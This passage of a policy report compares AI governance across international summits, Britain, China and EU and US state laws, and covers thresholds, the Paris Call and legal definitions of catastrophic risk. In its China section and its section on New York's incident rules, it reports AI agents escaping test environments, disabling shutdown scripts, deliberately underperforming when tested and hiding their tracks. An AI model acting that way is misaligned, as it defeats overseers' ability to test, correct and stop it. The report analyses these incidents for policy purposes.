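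The most specific plan was for ministers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, turned this into "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks". Companies promised more than the ministers did. OpenAI, Google, Meta and counterparts in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates voluntarily committed to set their own thresholds and hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds.

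### Paris: thresholds that never arrived

According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to use the Paris summit to define red lines for AI. But the French hosts named it the AI Action Summit, and by "action" they meant adoption, as CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* explains. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. A draft statement dated 30 January 2025, which Transformer's *Leaked* published before the summit, barely mentioned AI's risks, and experts called it a wasted opportunity. In the final version, governments praised the two earlier summits and promised further work on AI's risks to information, but did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that emphasised frontier risks, but that description fits Bletchley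 and Seoul much better.

About 60 countries and organisations signed the statement, including China, India and the EU. Britain and the United States refused, for nearly opposite reasons. British officials thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, and ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* also reports that Britain wanted it to go further on security. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

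### What changed at the British institute

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had set it up around the time of the Bletchley summit, building on a frontier AI taskforce that the government had started earlier in 2023 with £100 million. From the beginning it was a research body inside the technology department, not a regulator. Its founders gave it four areas to evaluate: dual-use capabilities such as help with weapons or hacking, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control.

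In February 2025 the government said explicitly that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, which the government listed as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the institute would work more closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle nevertheless maintained that the institute's work would not change.

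Its published work mostly supports him. In May 2024, under the old name, the institute reported tests of five leading language models on hacking, chemistry and biology, long unsupervised tasks, and the strength of their safeguards. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, covered the same subjects. It also gave results on whether models can copy themselves, which bears on loss of control, and on people's use of chatbots for emotional support, which is not usually considered a security matter. In the summer of 2025 the institute had also launched a fund for alignment research, which it would have had little reason to do if "security" had meant only hostile states and criminals.

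The institute's funding does not suggest a retreat either. It had about $80 million a year in 2026, according to an Associated Press comparison with the American testing centre. The new name probably mattered more for the work the institute would not take up, such as studying whether a hiring model discriminates. The change also suited the politics in Washington, where "safety" had become an unwelcome word. The Commerce Department dropped it from its own centre's name four months later.

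Britain's testers still depended on companies' cooperation. Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In the autumn, Kyle said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. But the government had published no such bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration.

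Other British documents describe AI differently. The National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible national emergencies, scores most entries for likelihood and impact. In the August 2023 edition, officials classed AI as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually weakens society, and gave it no score. Their examples were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. Three months later, the government asked 27 other countries to sign a warning about catastrophic harm. In 2025, officials moved the chronic risks into a separate analysis. The National Security Strategy of June 2025 treats AI largely as a technology in which Britain needs its own strength, which is closer to the American race framing.

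The risk register included no AI emergency for planners to prepare for, partly because it suits events such as floods, for which officials can describe a reasonable worst case. As a result, Britain's strongest words about AI were in a diplomatic text, and the language in the register, which guides its emergency planning, was much milder.

### New Delhi: security without danger

The United States and Britain joined the other countries again at the next summit, in February 2026, by endorsing the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) alongside China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

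It was the widest agreement of the series but had the least content on risk. The word "safety" does not appear. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments agreed that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and they recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The signatories mostly "take note of" items such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses, and a playbook on training workers, which does not oblige them to use any of these.

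The Indian hosts had reasons for this. Many of the countries present have no frontier developer and little computing power, and their governments want to know whether AI will help farmers and clinics before they worry about a model escaping its developer's control. But the hosts could have covered both development and catastrophic harm, as the short Bletchley Declaration had. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, criticised the text as weak and proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency that would set red lines and check that states kept to them. It also cited 145 professors in Germany who had just called for binding safety rules.

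Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing in Paris. It had objected that the Paris statement was too vague and contained too little on national security, but the New Delhi statement was at least as weak on both counts. Britain's choices matched those of the United States both times, and this and the reported delay to its AI bill suggest that it was following the American lead. The evidence is only circumstantial, however, and Britain could have signed a harmless text simply to please its Indian hosts.

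### The Paris Call

The escape of AI agents in summer 2026 led some governments to return to the language of safety. On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. They warned of systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Unlike earlier summit texts, which dealt with what models might do, the statement described incidents that had already happened. The countries proposed that UN members "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. On the same day, Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

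Seven weeks later Macron gathered about fifty participants, some of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from eight countries besides France, including Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, as well as the US Treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all of them signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society figures. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan as an early endorser, but the declaration names neither Japan nor Britain. BetaKit's *Government of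 Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join.

The signatories single out misuse, particularly in hacking and CBRN, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Loss of control, a "safety" risk at Bletchley, is thus a "security" risk here. At this level, the change of word made little difference to which dangers the governments named.

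They did undertake more than at the earlier summits, at least on paper:

- Governments, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluating models, and publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and a shared public repository.
- Developers would disclose their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and have a way to shut them down.
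- Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- Both would strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including possible losses of control.

Some of these are real duties because an outsider could check them, for example by seeing whether the repository exists in a year. Others, such as the plan to study a special mechanism for international cooperation, mean nothing without a further decision. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor penalties in the French presidency's account. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s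 Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA likewise thought the declaration lacked a means of enforcement.

The official French and Canadian versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification, which means checking that others have done what they promised. The version from the Élysée, the French presidency, lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version lists only the first three. Verification is the part of any arms control agreement that governments find hardest to accept. Drafting or a late edit may explain the difference, but readers of the two versions would come away with different ideas of what had been agreed.

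The French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That is fair if the emphasis is on commitments, but governments and companies had already signed a shared statement on testing at Bletchley, including the American and British governments, Google and Meta. The Call's promises are firmer, but the most important Bletchley signatories did not sign it. A testing framework without the American government can still cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed for themselves, but not Google's models or any Chinese developer's.

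The framework would draw on a network of national testing bodies that grew out of the Seoul summit. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but it has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Libnanews reports that Burnham offered the British institute's expertise at the meeting and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

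### The United Nations

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot require them to do so. Member states would have to negotiate the framework, and Trump had rejected the idea of global control two months earlier.

The UN already has a civilian process on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks once a year, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections.

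Member states also confined the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. The experts can assess whether a commercial model might escape its operators or help someone make a pathogen, but they can't assess a targeting system or a nuclear early-warning system. Unless states widen that mandate, a framework built on the panel's work would also start out without covering military AI.

Guterres's deadline falls in late November 2027, towards the end of Britain's G20 presidency. The United States and China are both G20 members, and neither has signed the Paris Call.

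## How does China describe AI escaping human control, and what rules back the words?

Since 2024, China's standards officials have published a yearly framework that goes further than any summit declaration in describing how AI might escape human control. But the framework is only guidance, and China's binding AI rules mostly cover content and social order. The country's State Security Minister describes advanced AI chiefly as a weapon in foreign hands.

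### From a remote scenario to a list of incidents

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a Chinese standards body, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. The framework's stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, so it had a foreign audience from the start.

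The drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the second version, in September 2025, added that an AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took this version as evidence of growing concern among China's technical experts and policy advisers, a separate group from its leaders.

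Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, explained the new principle in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, Wang wrote that the framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. This is macrosecuritization of a sort, but the framework is meant to protect the state and public order as well as humanity.

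TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* followed on 14 September 2026 and is much more concrete. It says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, or helping to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its development outruns their foresight and control. The framework no longer treats disobedient AI only as a future possibility. It lists seizing permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the ordinary faults of models, alongside inventing facts.

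A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Still others broke out of the test environment and into real systems while trying to raise their test scores. Similar incidents in the summer of 2026 also preceded the White House accord, so by September officials in both countries were reacting to much the same events.

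The framework still calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, it commits only to studying norms that everyone could accept. It also lists other countries' export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, in the same chapter that covers models refusing to shut down. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, points out that the framework also covers threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare". It argues that China sees AI risk as technology escaping the order of state and society, which is broader than escaping human control.

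### Xi's speech

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

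Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of the speech, said it contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control (*shikong*) specific to AI. In January he had warned of this danger from future technologies in general. The phrase does not appear in the ministry's English account, which has only the positive wording about human control. DigiChina also warns that "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The contributors were unsure whether China's leaders were worried about alignment.

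Two months later, TC260 repeated Xi's call for laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word in its own principle on loss of control. The idea had started in this standards committee and now carried the president's authority. That matters because Chinese officials look to the leader's phrases for direction, but it does not give any regulator new power.

In the same passage where he warned of a shared danger, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, most likely a complaint about American technology controls.

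### An enemy's weapon

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article in the CAC's own magazine. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, lists Chen's six risks:

- hostile forces that use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the country's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security"
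- hacking
- espionage and data leaks
- American technology controls and monopolies
- decisions by algorithm in "social governance"
- changes in warfare

Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and wrote that such abilities posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China and did not discuss China's own hacking.

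Chen's framing is almost purely threat-based, and an American official could say much of the same about China. Chen names adversaries and, as Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports, asks for more party control over AI and stricter government supervision. He cites the American use of AI in the war against Iran as proof that warfare has changed, and says whoever uses algorithms to aim more precisely will gain the initiative. In Cowhig's translation (*2026*, 2026), he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers".

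Chen wrote nothing about threats to human existence or about slowing AI down, according to Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before. The omission suggests that the security ministry ranks the dangers differently from TC260. It could also reflect the ministry's job of catching spies and protecting the party, since few intelligence chiefs in any country would start with alignment.

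The Foreign Ministry took a different line. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained that "threat narratives" about China's AI industry would make cooperation on regulation harder. A day later Guo called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said no country or company could solve the problem alone, as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. TC260's framework, written for Chinese companies as well as foreign readers, describes both a shared danger and an enemy. It therefore does not fit a division in which China describes the danger to foreigners and the enemy to its own officials.

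### What developers actually have to do

| Instrument | Legal force | Loss of control or CBRN misuse | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security review and registration of public AI services | Binding | Marginal | Content, starting with "core socialist values" |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but its AI clause adds no duties | No specific duty | AI development and safety in general |
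| Rules on AI companions | Binding | No | Protection of minors and other users |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Brief reference to frontier risks | Procedures for AI incidents |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidance, with mandatory standards for high-risk sectors | "Operational loss of control" | Security faults, human oversight, wider use of agents |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once adopted; still a draft | Not settled | Safety of agents |
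| General AI law | Under study | A scholar's proposal for a power to halt AI | Not settled |

China's strongest tool is registration. A company cannot launch a public AI service until it passes a government security review and registers. In principle, Chinese officials could use this process to refuse a model that resists shutdown. The United States has no equivalent, because its June 2026 order made early access voluntary.

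In practice, China's rules mostly address content. National standards for generative AI, which the government finalised in April 2025, cover 31 security risks in five categories, the first of which is violation of core socialist values, according to AI Safety in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after its contributors visited the Shanghai conference, concluded that regulators still concentrated on information security and politically sensitive material, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If so, the government's review requirements largely determine what the laboratories test.

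The amended Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI creates no new legal requirements. The 2025 emergency guidelines set up procedures for responding to AI incidents, but they refer only briefly to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The procedures would still be of some help if a model escaped, because they can be used for any kind of incident.

The framework has some force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is not mandatory law, but that regulators can measure a company against it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly argues that yearly updates to the framework let the CAC keep its influence without rushing into new legislation. A Chinese firm that ignored the framework would be taking a risk, but no one can say how large because the framework sets no penalty.

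China's rules on AI agents come closest to turning its language about control into duties. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The guidelines also promote 19 uses of agents and encourage the state to buy them.

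The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. An engineer would take that to mean an agent that deletes the wrong files or exceeds its permissions, which resembles "deviation", the mildest degree in Stix and colleagues' scheme. TC260's 90-page report on agents has a similar emphasis. It covers 11 threats, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

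An appendix to version 3.0 asks companies to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, to require human approval for high-risk actions, and to cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. These precautions limit the harm from an agent that makes mistakes, and they could also slow down one that was trying to escape.

China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. In Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, described it as the first of its kind in the world. A general AI law is further off. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. In August 2026, a Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into such a law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has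 proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or use of specific high-risk AI under strict conditions. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

There is even less on CBRN misuse. A government white paper on arms control in November 2025 described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the paper's sections on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention risks from AI, and suspects that the drafters may simply have wanted to publicise a workshop on chemicals that China had co-hosted. The CAC raised the biological risk in September 2026, but neither step put a duty on developers.

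In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely soon. This is the reverse of Cheney's one percent doctrine. CAICT focused its testing on hacking instead, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code from Chinese open-source models in 32.7 percent of attempts. The ranking predates the escapes of 2026, so officials may have changed their minds since. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance over models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

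### Does "safety" mean the same thing in Chinese and American policy?

Guo and Zhang, whose finding that *anquan* is closest to "stability" came up earlier, offer an explanation for this pattern of rules. Their corpus includes the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and counted which terms fell inside it together. For each pair of terms they computed normalised pointwise mutual information, which in its standard form is

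NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

where p is the share of windows that contain a term, or both terms. A score of 1 means that two terms only ever occur together, and 0 means that they meet no more often than chance would produce. Guo and Zhang dropped weak links and drew the remaining ones as a network. They then measured how many links each term has (degree centrality) and how well connected its neighbours are (eigenvector centrality), treating the second measure as a sign of where officials actually exercise power.

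Generated content (0.484) and labelling (0.460) had the highest eigenvector centrality in the Chinese network. In the American network, the highest scores were for education (0.437), employment and finance (0.401 each). Guo and Zhang conclude that China governs a flow of information, while the United States manages risks sector by sector. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different objects, so agreeing on the words does not help them coordinate.

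The finding on content fits the registration rules well. The finding on the meaning of "safety" has weaker support, judging by the word counts in the paper's tables. If the 15-word window moves one word at a time, it covers each word 15 times. "Robustness", the nearest neighbour of "safety" in the American texts, appears in exactly 15 windows, which suggests a single mention. "Stability" appears in 135 windows in the Chinese texts, or about nine mentions, and "health" in 975 in the European texts, or at least 65 mentions. The European finding has decent support, the Chinese one a little, and the American one hardly any.

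Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and that the meanings could shift after 2025. Version 3.0 seems to be such a shift. Testers in Beijing and London could run the same experiment on a model that disables its shutdown script, so incommensurability describes the rules on content better than the newest language on loss of control.

### Preparation or positioning?

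One reading is that China's officials are sincerely worried and are building up to real rules. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute known for its warnings about AI, collects official statements going back to 2023. That year, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and the language has become more specific each year since. China also has reason to worry about its own models. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

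Alternatively, China's words may be meant for diplomacy. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, said that in earlier talks the Chinese side "weren't really interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks" and mainly wanted to catch up. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports that American experts in those talks focused on safety while their Chinese counterparts brought up export controls. Sounding responsible also helps a country that wants to lead an international AI body, and Xi used his speech to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body whose founding agreement 29 countries signed that week, according to DW.

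McGuire took part in the talks, so he is not a neutral witness, and his account covers a period before Mythos and the escapes. The Americans showed rivalry too. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead".

TC260 probably didn't time version 3.0 for diplomacy, though it came out ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington. TC260 has released every version in September, and both the first and the third came out during China's annual cybersecurity week.

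The documents do not support treating China as having one opinion, as both readings do. TC260 and some researchers take loss of control seriously, the security ministry is preoccupied with foreign powers, and the content regulators still focus on content. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had raised AI safety as a topic but that "they haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". Xi's speech two months later gave the subject higher priority but did not settle the government's position. The mandatory agent standard will be more informative than another speech, because its drafters must decide whether to make companies test for the behaviour that version 3.0 describes, such as resisting shutdown, or only for leaked data and excessive permissions.

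## How do laws turn "catastrophic" into a test that a model can meet or fail?

The drafters of China's agent standard have to describe a feared disaster in a way that lets a company tell whether a rule applies to it. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have already faced this problem, and they mostly solved it in two steps. They first picked out models by the amount of computing used to train them, then described the harm that a developer must look for.

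These laws have developers assess the risks of their own models, and none requires a model to pass an official test. A developer breaks the law if it skips the assessment, misreports it or ignores its own published rules. The EU comes closest to a pass-or-fail test, because the European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

| Instrument | Trigger | Harm that counts | Main duty | Penalty |
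| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules (since August 2025) | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no number | Evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Above 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident with a listed cause | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
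| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus faster reports and a filing with the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Biden's order (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | "Serious risk" to security, the economy or public health; no number | Report training plans and test results | None in the order |
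| Trump's order (June 2026) | A secret hacking benchmark | None stated | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | None for developers |
| Proposed hazard scale (November 2026) | Hazard levels, not yet written | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control; no number | Safeguards to match the level; resident federal examiners | Civil liability, spelled out only for defence AI |

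Binding rules of this kind are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU requires a developer to evaluate its model.

### Counting operations

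Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and engineers can estimate the total before they start. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold but less than a fifth of the American one.

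In the EU, a count above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" the Act targets, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company can contest this classification by showing, from what the model can do, that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on evidence of its capabilities.

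California and New York offer no such route. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside both laws, even if it is very good at designing pathogens. New York's legislators closed one loophole by counting the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) along with the original run. As of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues estimated that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had trained their models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so neither company would count as a frontier developer in California.

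### What the EU means by "systemic"

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

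A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will still be able to do so in three years, when it is no longer among the most advanced. It would still be above the computing threshold, but tying the danger to the frontier would let its developer argue that its abilities had become ordinary.

A code of practice, which companies may choose to sign, makes the definition more specific by naming four risks that signatories must always analyse: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation (distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale). Signatories must also look for other risks of the kinds listed in the Act. A company that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must still prove to the Commission that it complies with its duties in some other adequate way, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the rules as amended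 in July 2026.

The drafters seem to have had in mind a faulty product that spreads through a single market because thousands of other products are built on it. Product regulators can also usually impose large fines. Under the European Union's *Article 101*, a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million.

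### More than 50 people, in one incident

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) followed on 29 September 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly described it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill. New York's legislators had passed their own law, the RAISE Act, then replaced its text with one close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

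The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, defines catastrophic risk in the same terms as California. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
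- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in a similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In New York, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

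These legislators had in mind a sudden disaster with a death toll, property damage and a more or less identifiable cause. They set a threshold for the harm but not for its likelihood, so a company that thought its model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to 60 deaths would have to decide for itself whether that risk was "material". American nuclear regulators, by contrast, use a benchmark of about one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of running a reactor.

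The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a large developer write most of its own test. The developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them. It could legally set the thresholds high, follow them and release a model that many experts would consider dangerous. Publication is the main check, since rivals, journalists and employees can read the framework and object.

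Both states also require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York goes somewhat further by barring large developers from developing or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general can seek these penalties only from large developers, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue would have some reporting duties but would not face these fines for neglecting them.

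New York's law would probably not have required developers to report most of the agent escapes in the summer of 2026. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Deceiving the developer counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and materially raises the catastrophic risk. The agent that seemed to hide its tracks was in a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether its behavior counts. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* has nearly the same wording.

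### Measuring the ability itself

Biden's 2023 order came closer to describing a dangerous model directly. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that is, or could easily be made, very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were making CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to develop, powerful hacking, and evading human control through deception. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because users can often get round safeguards and a thief who steals the weights can remove them. But until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria, officials relied on computing thresholds to decide who had to report.

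Under the June 2026 order, officials identify "covered frontier models" solely by their hacking ability. Agencies must develop and maintain a secret benchmark, so they can presumably raise the threshold without a new law as models improve. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's published criteria. The officials who wrote the order were worried about criminals and spies having a powerful tool.

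Since then, practice may have moved away from the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. That month ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that even which models it covers is unclear. If these accounts are right, American developers face a test that can stop a release, but outsiders can't see what a model must do to pass.

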